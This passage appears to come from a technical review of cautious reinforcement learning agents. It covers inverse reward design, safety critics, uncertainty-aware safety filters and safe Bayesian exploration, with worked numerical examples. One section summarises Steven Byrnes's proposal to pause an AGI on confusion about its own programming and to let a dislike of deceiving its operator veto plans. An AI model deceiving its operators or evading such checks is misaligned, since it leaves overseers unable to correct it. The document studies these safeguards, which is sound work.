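The grid was simpler than a real road. The agent knew exactly how each action would move the car and was unsure only about rewards, whereas a driver on snow is also unsure whether the brakes will work. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that when the effects of actions are uncertain, a sound method seems to need very complex policies that depend on everything that has happened so far. Their planner is also tabular (it stores a separate entry for every state), and it must evaluate each policy exactly to find the worst models. Camera images would produce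 far too many states for that. Finally, the agent gets no rewards and learns nothing after training, so it would treat a boot the same way no matter how many it had already seen.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write reward functions by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and gives each terrain a weight. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice hadn't considered. Her weights don't penalise lava, so a robot that follows them drives straight into it.

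In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's weights as evidence of what she wanted. It assumes that she probably chose weights that produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ for the weights she wanted and $\tilde{M}$ for her training map. The vector $\tilde{\phi}$ counts how many squares of each terrain the robot crosses on that map if it follows her written weights. A larger $\beta$ means the robot trusts her skill more. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over the wanted weights from the written ones.

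If the robot crosses ten squares of dirt, one of grass and none of lava, then

$$w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi} = 10\,w^*_{\text{dirt}} + 1\,w^*_{\text{grass}} + 0\,w^*_{\text{lava}}$$

The last term is zero whatever Alice thinks of lava. The robot therefore learns something about dirt and grass from her weights, but it stays exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

The same reasoning helps when two sensors that always agreed in training disagree on a new map. In another of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' maps, some squares look like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Alice's weights happened to rely on one sensor, so a robot that takes them literally follows that sensor and goes to those squares. The robot that reasons about her intentions allows for the possibility that either sensor was the one that mattered, and goes to a target on which both agree.

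### Why uncertainty about lava may change nothing

Being unsure about lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot loses 1 unit of reward for the time it takes to cross each square, and the weight of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses five squares, three of them lava, while the detour crosses nine squares of dirt.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average | Lowest |
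|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −35 | −5 | 25 | −5 | −35 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises its average reward drives through the lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) explains that maximising the expected reward over the candidate reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. The mean weight of lava is 0 here, so the robot plans as if lava were certain to be harmless. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point about inverse reward design in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). To avoid the lava, the robot also needs risk-averse planning, such as choosing the route with the better worst case.

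There are two exceptions. If the robot starts out believing that unknown terrain is more often bad than good, the mean weight is negative and the detour may be better even on average. If the robot can ask Alice about lava before it sets off, uncertainty matters even if it is not averse to risk. It would take the detour if the weight was −10 and the direct route otherwise, averaging about 3.7. Alice's answer therefore raises its average by 8.7, far more than it would lose through a short delay.

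*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including taking the worst case for each state or for the whole route. Suppose a route crosses one red square and one blue one. Under one reward function red is worth −10 and blue 10, and under another the values are swapped. The whole route is worth 0 under both, so its worst case is 0. But if the robot takes the worst case for each square separately, it scores the route at −20, a total that neither reward function gives. Over a long route, these separate worst cases add up. A third option compares each state with a familiar baseline, which helps if one of the reward functions scores everything low.

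Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their risk-averse robot did substantially better than one that took the written reward literally. They also tested it without a ready-made label for lava, so it had to use raw sensor readings. All the tests used small grid maps, and the exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for every reward function that Alice might have written. A faster approximation treats her weights as if she had shown the robot $\beta$ examples of good driving.

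The robot would avoid a strip of purple carpet for the same reason as lava, since neither appeared on Alice's maps. If it also treated ceiling colour as something that could affect the reward, every square under a black ceiling would be suspect too. Uncertainty about reward can be almost as unspecific as a novelty score when the agent allows for any feature to matter. To make it more specific, the designer has to rule some features out or give the robot experience in which they vary without affecting the reward.

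### From single steps to whole returns

The reward models in the image tests concern one step, but an agent that can get into trouble later needs to know how uncertain its return is. The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next action, a relation called the Bellman equation. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017), by O'Donoghue and colleagues, sets out a similar relation for uncertainty. With discounting, it has the form

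$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[u(s',a')\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the local uncertainty about a single step, $u$ is the uncertainty about the Q-value, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Both uncertainties are variances, which is why the discount factor is squared.

Take a robot three steps from a stairwell that it has never entered. The next three steps are completely familiar, but the reward at the stairwell has a standard deviation of 3, or a variance of 9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the variance of the return at the robot's present position is

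$$0.9^6 \times 9 \approx 4.8$$

so the standard deviation is about 2.2. A gate that checked only the next step would find no uncertainty at all until the robot reached the top of the stairs.

The expectation in the equation is taken under the agent's own policy. If the policy turns the robot back before the stairwell, the stairwell adds nothing to $u$, and the robot can use the corridor freely. If the policy has no way to turn it back, the uncertainty spreads to every position that leads to the stairs, and a gate that penalizes this uncertainty could stop the robot much too early.

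The equation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose the reward for each step along a very long corridor has a standard deviation of 0.1. The return then has a standard deviation of about 0.23 if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 1 if they all have the same cause, such as a floor that may be slippery throughout. An ensemble can capture this larger uncertainty if each member predicts the whole return under its own assumption about the floor, because the differences between their predictions then include the shared error.

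Outside small problems, *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) derives the local uncertainty $\nu$ from pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has met similar states. Because pseudo-counts measure familiarity, the method may predict how much novelty lies ahead rather than how good or bad what the agent finds might be.

### Recent work on uncertain value functions

Neural networks make it harder to carry uncertainty from one step to the next. Diaz-Bone and colleagues, whose random prior functions keep ensemble members apart where there is no data, found that those functions interfere with learning about returns. If $g$ is a member's random function, the part of the network that learns is in effect trained on the altered reward

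$$\tilde{r} = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

If the true reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the random values are 0.8 for the next step and −0.5 for the current one, the altered reward is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - (-0.5) = 2.22$. The error of 1.22 is unrelated to the task, and later predictions build on it.

Their remedy gives each job to a separate network. The first learns the ordinary value from the true reward. The second learns to cancel the random function in states the agent has visited. The third carries the remainder back from later states to earlier ones. In a simulated task where a cart swings up a pole, with the jobs separated, the uncertainty estimates picked out unfamiliar states better and were more closely related to the actual errors in value. Passing back the size of each remainder without its sign also helped exploration, because remainders of 2 and −2 could otherwise cancel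 out.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also found that networks can lose their ability to adapt. As the agent gains experience, uncertainty falls in some places and the places worth exploring change. But after much training, many of a network's units became inactive and exploration stalled. The researchers prevented this by regularly moving the weights partway back towards random values. A cautious agent could have a similar problem if its network stopped adapting, because its estimated uncertainty about a corridor might stay high even after the corridor became familiar.

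However, the second network learns to cancel the random function wherever the agent has been, whatever reward it received there. The third network therefore adds up future novelty, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues themselves describe as an estimate of "reachable novelty". A room with a black ceiling could score highly even if nothing in it affected the reward. They use the score as a bonus to attract an exploring agent, and irrelevant novelty does little harm in that role. They do not test the score as a reason to stop, and they do not guarantee that the uncertainty is accurate.

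Ma and Lee do offer a guarantee for their agent, which relies on the estimated reward less when it is uncertain. They prove that its total regret grows at close to the lowest rate that any method could achieve. At each step, the regret is

$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$$

the value of the best policy from the current state minus the value of the agent's own policy from the same state. A robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken its wheels has a regret of zero from then on, because no policy could do any better from there. A proof of efficient exploration is thus no evidence that the agent would avoid irreversible harm. A designer could build a cautious agent from the same components by turning the bonus into a penalty, or could estimate safety violations separately from reward, but neither paper reports such a test.

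### Confusion and conflict

All these methods measure disagreement about how much reward an action will bring. An agent may also hesitate because it knows that a plan is good in one way and bad in another. Steven Byrnes distinguishes the two cases in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines with abilities as broad as a person's. He considers a design that resembles his account of the human brain and calls the post "half-baked speculation".

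In Byrnes's sense, confusion arises when two parts of the agent's model of the world that have both predicted well in the past contradict each other. One might predict that a door is locked and the other that it is open. Conflict arises when the parts of a plan fit together but have very different predicted rewards. His example is the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives only by causing a death. Looking at the door can resolve the confusion, but someone facing the trolley problem may know all the facts and still feel conflicted.

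Byrnes argues that an agent will usually have no stored prediction for a whole plan, because it has never met that exact combination of parts before. It has to combine its predictions for the parts, and it could use the lowest, the average, the highest or anything in between. Suppose a plan has three parts with predicted rewards of 5, 4 and −8, and doing nothing is worth 0. The highest prediction is 5 and the average is about 0.3, so the agent would go ahead under either rule. The lowest is −8, so under that rule it would do nothing. Byrnes calls choosing by the lowest prediction conservatism, because any part predicted to be worse than doing nothing is enough to rule out the plan.

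The minimum here picks the worst aspect of a plan, and the predictions for all the aspects could be accurate together. In the reward ensembles, it picked the most pessimistic of several estimates for one action, at most one of which could be exactly right. An average can hide a disaster among many small benefits. If 99 aspects of a plan are each worth 2 and one is worth −100, the average is still 0.98. But the veto has the same weakness as the robot that monitored 50 irrelevant features, because the more aspects a harmless plan has, the more likely it is that one mistaken negative prediction will block it.

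Byrnes says he isn't sure what should happen when the agent is confused, because the cause may be harmless, such as a narrow misunderstanding about how proteins move. He suggests flagging confusion only when it involves concepts critical for safety, such as the agent's own programming or corrections from its supervisor. The system would then pause automatically while people investigated, or turn the agent's attention to something else. This applies type-specific uncertainty to ideas instead of physical outcomes. The agent could go on puzzling over proteins, but someone would have to choose the safety-critical concepts and find them inside the agent's model, and Byrnes does not explain how to do either.

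Byrnes also suggests that human operators could help settle conflicts. They would pause the agent, suppress one side of the conflict and look at the thought that followed. They would then rewind, do the same for the other side, and reinforce whichever result they preferred. This would require tools for reading the agent's thoughts. Detecting a conflict also requires a threshold, and he has no method for setting one that neither paralyses the agent nor misses important cases.

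Byrnes's scheme has to treat doing nothing as an acceptable default, because an agent that vetoed every option would otherwise have nothing left to choose. A reader asked whether it would sometimes be better for the agent to keep its options open while it gathered information and talked to others. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy for an AGI, as it is for people. He had proposed the veto because he did not yet trust such a system's other motives. He thought it would be easier to let the agent's dislike of deceiving its operator block a plan on its own than to make sure that its other motives never outweighed that dislike.

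## Safety estimates and safe sets during exploration

Byrnes's veto would keep an agent from trading deception off against its other motives. Engineers who train robots by trial and error often treat physical harm in a similar way. The reward measures progress on the task, a separate estimate measures danger, and a gate blocks any action whose estimated danger is too high, whatever its expected reward.

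### Why harm gets its own estimate

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an accident happens. Suppose a robot is asked to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. A fast grab earns a reward of 10 but tips the carton over 20 per cent of the time. A slow grab earns 7 and tips it over 1 per cent of the time, and leaving the carton alone earns 0.

| Penalty for tipping the carton | Fast grab | Slow grab | Leave it |
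|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 6 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −190 | −3 | 0 |

The robot grabs fast if the penalty is 10 and never fetches the milk if it is 1,000. A penalty of 20 works until the designer doubles the reward for fetching milk. The fast grab then scores 16 and the slow one 13.8. If a rule instead forbids any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of an accident, the robot grabs slowly whatever the reward.

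In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) compared methods that combine reward and safety in one objective with a method that estimates safety separately. In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. The combined methods were fairly sensitive to the size of the penalty. Across the tests, they often completed about as many tasks as the method with a separate safety estimate, but had many more accidents.

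The separate safety estimate usually counts an accident as 1 and anything else as 0, so spilled milk and a broken arm count the same unless the designer gives each its own limit.

### From accidents to a safety critic

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the robot breaks a safety rule at step $t$, for example by pressing too hard, and 0 otherwise. This signal alone comes too late to prevent anything. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained a safety critic to predict future violations. It estimates

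$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{k}\, c_{t+k}\right]$$

where $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes distant violations count for less. An attempt ends at its first violation, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the sum is therefore the probability that the robot ever breaks the rule.

To learn this from single steps, the critic separates the present step from the rest:

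$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for risk. The factor $(1 - c_t)$ removes the future risk term once a violation has ended the attempt. Suppose $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$ and a robot is pushing a USB connector into its slot. Once the connector has jammed, the next push always exceeds the force limit, so that push has a risk of 0.9. An earlier push that jams the connector half the time, and otherwise does no harm, has a risk of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.405$. The critic can learn that the earlier push is dangerous even though that push didn't exceed the force limit.

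Discounting also limits how early a gate can react. For USB insertion, Shithil and Liu use a discount factor of 0.99 and block actions with a risk of 0.65 or more. A violation certain to happen in 42 steps has a risk of 0.66, but at 43 steps the risk is just below the limit. The robot takes ten steps a second, so even a perfect critic would trigger the gate only about four seconds before the violation.

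### Blocking an action and recovering

In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, a task policy proposes each action and a critic estimates its risk. If the risk exceeds a limit, a recovery policy trained to reduce risk acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy train on recorded accidents before the robot starts its task. To collect accidents for the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in different spots and steered it into the nearest obstacle.

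A task policy can keep proposing the same dangerous push if the robot blocks it and records only the recovery movement, because the policy never learns what its proposal led to. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with the outcome of the recovery movement. In the task policy's data, the push then appears to move the arm back. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the block-lifting task.

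Across six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a surgical research arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it achieved three times as many, although each method had only three runs. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the gate had detected the danger but the fallback action failed to avert it.

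The protection depends on the critic's accuracy. When Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped the training on recorded accidents, performance on the block-lifting task fell sharply. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, and performance worsened with fewer. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports failures even with the risk limit set to zero, mainly because of the critic's errors early in training. Its critic is trained to overestimate risk, but *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that such training makes estimates cautious on average, so the risk estimate for a particular state can still be too low.

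Even if the robot has never pushed a connector past a loose cable, the critic might output a risk of 0.1 only because most of the pushes in its records were harmless. A gate that checks only risk would allow the push.

Shithil and Liu measured how accurate an ordinary safety critic remains when the scene changes. Their measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe attempts caught and the share of safe attempts passed, so chance is 0.5. In a simulated task with a stack of blocks, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.66 when they changed the camera angles and the position of the stack. On the real USB task, it fell from 0.70 to 0.58 when they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables.

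### Risk and uncertainty from one network

Shithil and Liu's system, SEVI, adds a check on how much evidence supports the risk estimate. For each proposed action, its evidential network outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{epi}}^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

$m$ is the predicted log-odds of a violation, $\nu$ is the strength of the evidence for that prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise. Training penalizes the network for combining strong evidence with a large error. The robot runs two such networks and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainty estimates.

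Suppose two actions both have $m = -2$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives each a risk of 0.12. If $\nu$ is 10 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their uncertainties are 0.05 and 1. The limits for the USB task are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so the first action runs and the recovery policy replaces the second.

The second action is probably safe by the gate's standard. Its log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and the risk would reach 0.65 only if they were 2.6 standard deviations above the estimate. A rule like McAllister and colleagues' adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimate and applies one limit to the result. With a multiple of 2, it would allow the action. SEVI measures uncertainty about the right quantity, but the gate doesn't check whether resolving that uncertainty could change the decision. This can cause false stops, although a separate limit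 gives some protection if the network understates its uncertainty.

To train the recovery policy, Shithil and Liu steered the robot by remote control from near failure back to a safer position. They did this 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times on the real robot. The policy's reward rises as the predicted risk falls, and a second training term keeps the policy close to the human demonstrations. The reward doesn't include uncertainty, and the gate doesn't check the recovery action. When the robot stops for lack of evidence, only the demonstrations guide it back towards familiar positions.

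The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes both limits, so control can switch back and forth when the robot is close to danger. Shithil and Liu observed this mainly early in training. In a representative run on the real robot, the recovery policy took over less often as the task policy improved. The network takes 2.6 milliseconds to check an action on the real robot, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for a five-member ensemble.

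### What the robot trials found

One simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The other was to carry a square nut to a peg and fit it on. The real robot had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Shithil and Liu trained each method five times on each simulated task and in three separate three-hour sessions on the real robot. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run and the success rate of the final policy on the USB task.

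| Gate | Blocks | Nut | USB | USB success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
| Evidential critic, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| Evidential critic, risk and uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The evidential critic did not clearly improve on the ordinary one until the gate also used the evidential critic's uncertainty. Across the three tasks, this second limit cut unsafe events from 626 to 479, or by 23.5 per cent. The nut task accounted for more than half of these events and had the smallest reduction, 13.9 per cent. Unsafe events fell by 34.2 per cent in the block task and 53.1 per cent in the USB connector task.

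The combined gate also had 31.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than a gate that used only uncertainty. This implies that the uncertainty-only gate had about 695 events, more than either risk-only gate. An uncertainty-only gate lets the robot take an action even when the critic confidently predicts that it will end badly.

Even the uncertainty-only gate measures uncertainty about the risk of a violation, so this comparison doesn't test a generic novelty alarm. Testing one would have required a gate based on, say, how unusual the camera images were. Shithil and Liu computed a similar score, the distance between a scene's features and those of familiar scenes, but used it only to confirm that the scenes had changed. It averaged about 1.2 for familiar USB scenes and exceeded 8.5 for the changed ones.

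They also report that in familiar USB scenes, SEVI's full critic caught 82 per cent of unsafe attempts and passed 86 per cent of safe ones. In changed scenes, it still passed 91 per cent of safe attempts but caught only 57 per cent of unsafe ones. This suggests that an alarm with a distance limit low enough to flag the changed scenes would have caught more of the hazards there, but would also have flagged the safe attempts.

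Shithil and Liu also checked whether the uncertainty reflects a lack of data. They trained the critic on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the robot getting stuck between two ports, and the uncertainty there fell as the number of recordings grew. Since every recording ended in failure, the predicted risk should rise as the uncertainty falls. The gate should then keep blocking the robot, but because the predicted risk is high rather than because data is lacking.

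Each method had only three sessions, although the gap on the USB task (15 events against 32) is large compared with the spread between sessions (4 or 5 events). The system also has no formal guarantee, and even with the full gate the real robot had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes.

### Counting unpredictable outcomes as failures

A safety critic learns the risk of an action from recorded steps. A latent safety filter works out the danger by imagining what could follow. It uses a world model that compresses camera images into a short code, $z$, and predicts how each action changes the code. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give each code a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a classifier detects a failure. Leaving out a discount used in training, the safety value of a code is

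$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next code. This is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to avoid failure. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now, and would fall as low as 0.3 if the robot moved left and −0.2 if it moved right. The safety value is 0.3, so the position is safe as long as the robot can still move left. The gate blocks an action if the state it leads to has too low a value, and the fallback action is the one with the highest value.

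The world model can be badly wrong about places it has no data on. In a simulation, Seo and colleagues had a model predict what would happen when a car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from its training data. The model predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe spot, so driving in looked harmless. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that a safety policy can exploit such errors. The policy looks for the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action may rank first because its prediction is wrong.

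Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat an outcome that the model cannot predict as a failure. On the robot tasks, five small networks predict the next code, and a measure of their disagreement, $u$, separates ignorance from chance. The filter then uses the margin

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit on uncertainty and $\kappa$ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative whenever $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, so the filter steers away from unpredictable outcomes several steps in advance, as it does from known failures.

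They tested versions of the filter on a simulated block-pulling task from 1,000 starting positions:

| What the filter counts as failure | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high ignorance | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

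The filter in the third row reduced failures by a third compared with the one in the second row, but it replaced five times as many actions. The last version, which does not separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to randomness, had slightly fewer failures but ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts.

Seo and colleagues also built the caution into the task policy itself by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from its reward. That policy failed in 63 per cent of attempts. Adding the separate filter reduced failures to 26 per cent but raised timeouts from 1 to 33 per cent.

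On a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with the full filter and in 82 per cent with the filter for known failures. Every sequence was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the filter would interrupt safe play. A person operating the robot could still tilt and pull blocks carefully with the filter on, but the paper does not report how often the filter stopped safe moves.

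The uncertainty term helps more when there is less data. When the simulated car's filter was trained only on 1,000 trips that stayed safe, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 with the term and 0.50 without it. After Seo and colleagues added 1,000 random trips, some of which ended in failure, both versions scored 0.97.

This filter measures uncertainty about the next code, which summarises the whole scene, while SEVI measures uncertainty about the chance of a violation. The filter will therefore avoid an unpredictable outcome even when it is harmless. Seo and colleagues met this problem with the simulated car, which was safe but on unfamiliar ground whenever it left the mapped square. They switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the square by tracking the car's true position, which a real robot would seldom know.

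When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of a Jenga block, the uncertainty stayed below the limit, so the filter did not intervene and the robot continued. More drastic changes to the scene made even the fallback action too uncertain, and the robot halted. SEVI lacks this check on the fallback action.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) ties the uncertainty more closely to harm. After each step, the robot compares the code it predicted with the one it infers from the new image, and uses the errors to estimate how far off its next prediction could be. It then takes the lowest safety value among the codes within that range. If all of those codes are safe, the robot need not stop, even when its prediction error is large.

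A latent safety filter cannot respond to a detail that the latent code leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can share one code, so the filter must treat them alike. The paper compares three ways of adding safety labels. A separate encoder trained only on those labels blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

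### Expanding a set of known safe states

A safety critic needs examples of accidents. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to explore without having any. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it starts from a set of inputs that are known to be safe, and uses upper and lower bounds on an unknown function to enlarge the set. The function might measure how steadily a drone flies with given controller settings. A new point $s$ joins the set if some safe point $s'$ satisfies

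$$l(s') - L\,d(s, s') \geq h$$

where $l(s')$ is the lower confidence bound on safety at $s'$, $d$ the distance between the points and $h$ the safety limit. The constant $L$ is the most that safety can change per unit of distance, an assumption called Lipschitz continuity.

Suppose a robot measures the grip of a corridor floor and must stay where the grip is at least 2. The designer knows that grip changes by at most 1 per metre. The robot starts at 0 metres and can measure only where it stands.

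| Where it measures | Estimated grip | Lower bound | Safe as far as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 5.5 ± 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 m |
| 3.0 m | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 m |
| 4.5 m | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 m |
| 4.5 m, repeatedly | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 m |

After the first measurement, the grip at 3 metres could be from 2 to 9. The robot can go there because even a grip of 2 is acceptable, and going is useful because a high value would show that more of the corridor is safe. Points whose upper bound could enlarge the safe set are called expanders, and the robot visits the one with the widest range. At 4.5 metres, the first measurement doesn't enlarge the safe set, but repeated ones narrow the range enough to add another 40 centimetres.

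A measurement at one spot is evidence about the next spot, so the robot can learn that a step is safe before taking it. This avoids the problem of a gate that requires nine attempts at an action before allowing it, and so blocks the first.

When the agent must also do a task well, SafeOpt considers safe points that might perform best. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) defines these as safe points whose upper bound on performance is above the highest lower bound. The algorithm chooses the most uncertain point from the two groups. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that the most uncertain points usually lie at the edge of the safe set, which makes exploration efficient.

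### Getting back from a safe place

SafeOpt can try any safe setting next, but a robot has to travel between positions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to agents that move from state to state. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state only if it passes the safety test, the agent can reach it from the current safe set, and a safe route leads back. A flat crater floor might meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the agent could drive down the slope but not climb out.

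They simulated a rover on a map of real Martian terrain, 120 metres by 70. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees, so that it could rise at most 47 centimetres over each metre. It explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe move. Leaving out parts of the method showed what each contributed:

- Without the requirement of a way back, the rover soon got stuck.
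- Without the safety limit, it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of steps.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a set accuracy. The proof assumes a safe starting area, exact knowledge of where each action leads, and a safety function that is smooth to a known degree. The rover experiment did not fully meet the proof's conditions. The researchers used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires because the full ones would have made the rover too cautious. They also tuned the smoothness settings and used $L$ only to choose expanders.

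### What smoothness assumes

Turchetta and colleagues accept that no method can guarantee safe exploration without prior knowledge, for example if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. In the corridor, a patch of oil 2 metres from the start would break the assumption that grip changes by at most 1 per metre. The robot would drive onto it, because after the first measurement it already counted the floor as safe up to 3 metres. If the designer allowed for a change of 10 per metre, the robot could count only the first 30 centimetres as safe. A larger, more cautious value of $L$ can thus paralyse the robot again, while a smaller one leaves it exposed to sudden changes.

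*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* points out that some popular versions of SafeOpt compute the safe set without $L$. They rely instead on the confidence intervals of a statistical model, which makes its own assumption about how similar neighbouring points are. Many versions also never remove a point from the safe set. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes an algorithm that ensures this by keeping only the overlap between old and new intervals. This rule makes sense if the function stays the same, but if conditions change, an unsafe point could remain in the safe set, such as a floor that was dry in the morning and has since been mopped.

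Distance in metres is a reasonable guide to how much a floor's grip can change, but camera images have no such obvious measure. A robot that measured distance in pixels would again have trouble with the black ceiling. It could also add the top of a staircase to its safe set, because an image of the staircase may differ from one of a flat corridor by only a few dark lines.

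## Setting and testing the threshold for stopping

Shithil and Liu let their robot push a USB connector unless the predicted risk of a violation reached 0.65. The same limit would be reckless for a car approaching a pedestrian. A sensible threshold depends on how severe the harm would be, how much stopping would disrupt the task, and how much the agent can learn by stopping.

### The same risk, two decisions

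Suppose a task is worth 1 and has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm. The agent can act at once, abandon the task for a value of 0, or look first. A look costs 0.5 and reveals any harm, in which case the agent abandons the task. If harm costs 100, the two options that could complete the task are worth

$$\text{act} = 1 - 0.02 \times 100 = -1, \qquad \text{look first} = 0.98 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.48$$

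so the agent should look. If harm costs 5, acting is worth 0.9. Looking first is still worth 0.48, because an agent that looks never causes the harm, so the agent should act at once. It is equally uncertain in both cases, but the better decision is different.

The value of information is the amount by which an answer would raise the expected value of the best decision:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

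where $y$ is the answer and $V(a)$ the value of action $a$. With a free look, the agent would average 0.98 in both cases. Without one, its best choice is to abandon the task for 0 if harm costs 100, and to act for 0.9 if harm costs 5. The information is therefore worth 0.98 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, and only the first figure exceeds the price of 0.5.

The same calculation gives a threshold for any probability of harm $p$. If harm costs $H$ and a look costs $c$, looking beats acting when

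$$p\,(H - 1) > c$$

and it beats abandoning the task when $1 - p > c$.

| Cost of harm | Act at once | Look first | Abandon the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 50% | above 50% |
| 5 | below 12.5% | 12.5% to 50% | above 50% |
| 1.5 | below 67% | never | above 67% |

Looking is worthless when nothing the agent could see would change its action. If the penalty for harm is only 0.5, the agent still gains 0.5 by completing the task and causing the harm, so it would act whatever it saw. This is true even when the chance of harm is 50 per cent and the agent is as uncertain as it can be. Similarly, a robot under a black ceiling gains nothing by asking about the ceiling if it would drive straight ahead after any plausible answer.

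Looks also make mistakes. If harm costs 100 and the look misses one hazard in five, looking first is worth

$$0.98 - 0.5 - 0.02 \times 0.2 \times 99 \approx 0.08$$

At one missed hazard in four, it would be slightly better to abandon the task.

### Pricing a question before asking it

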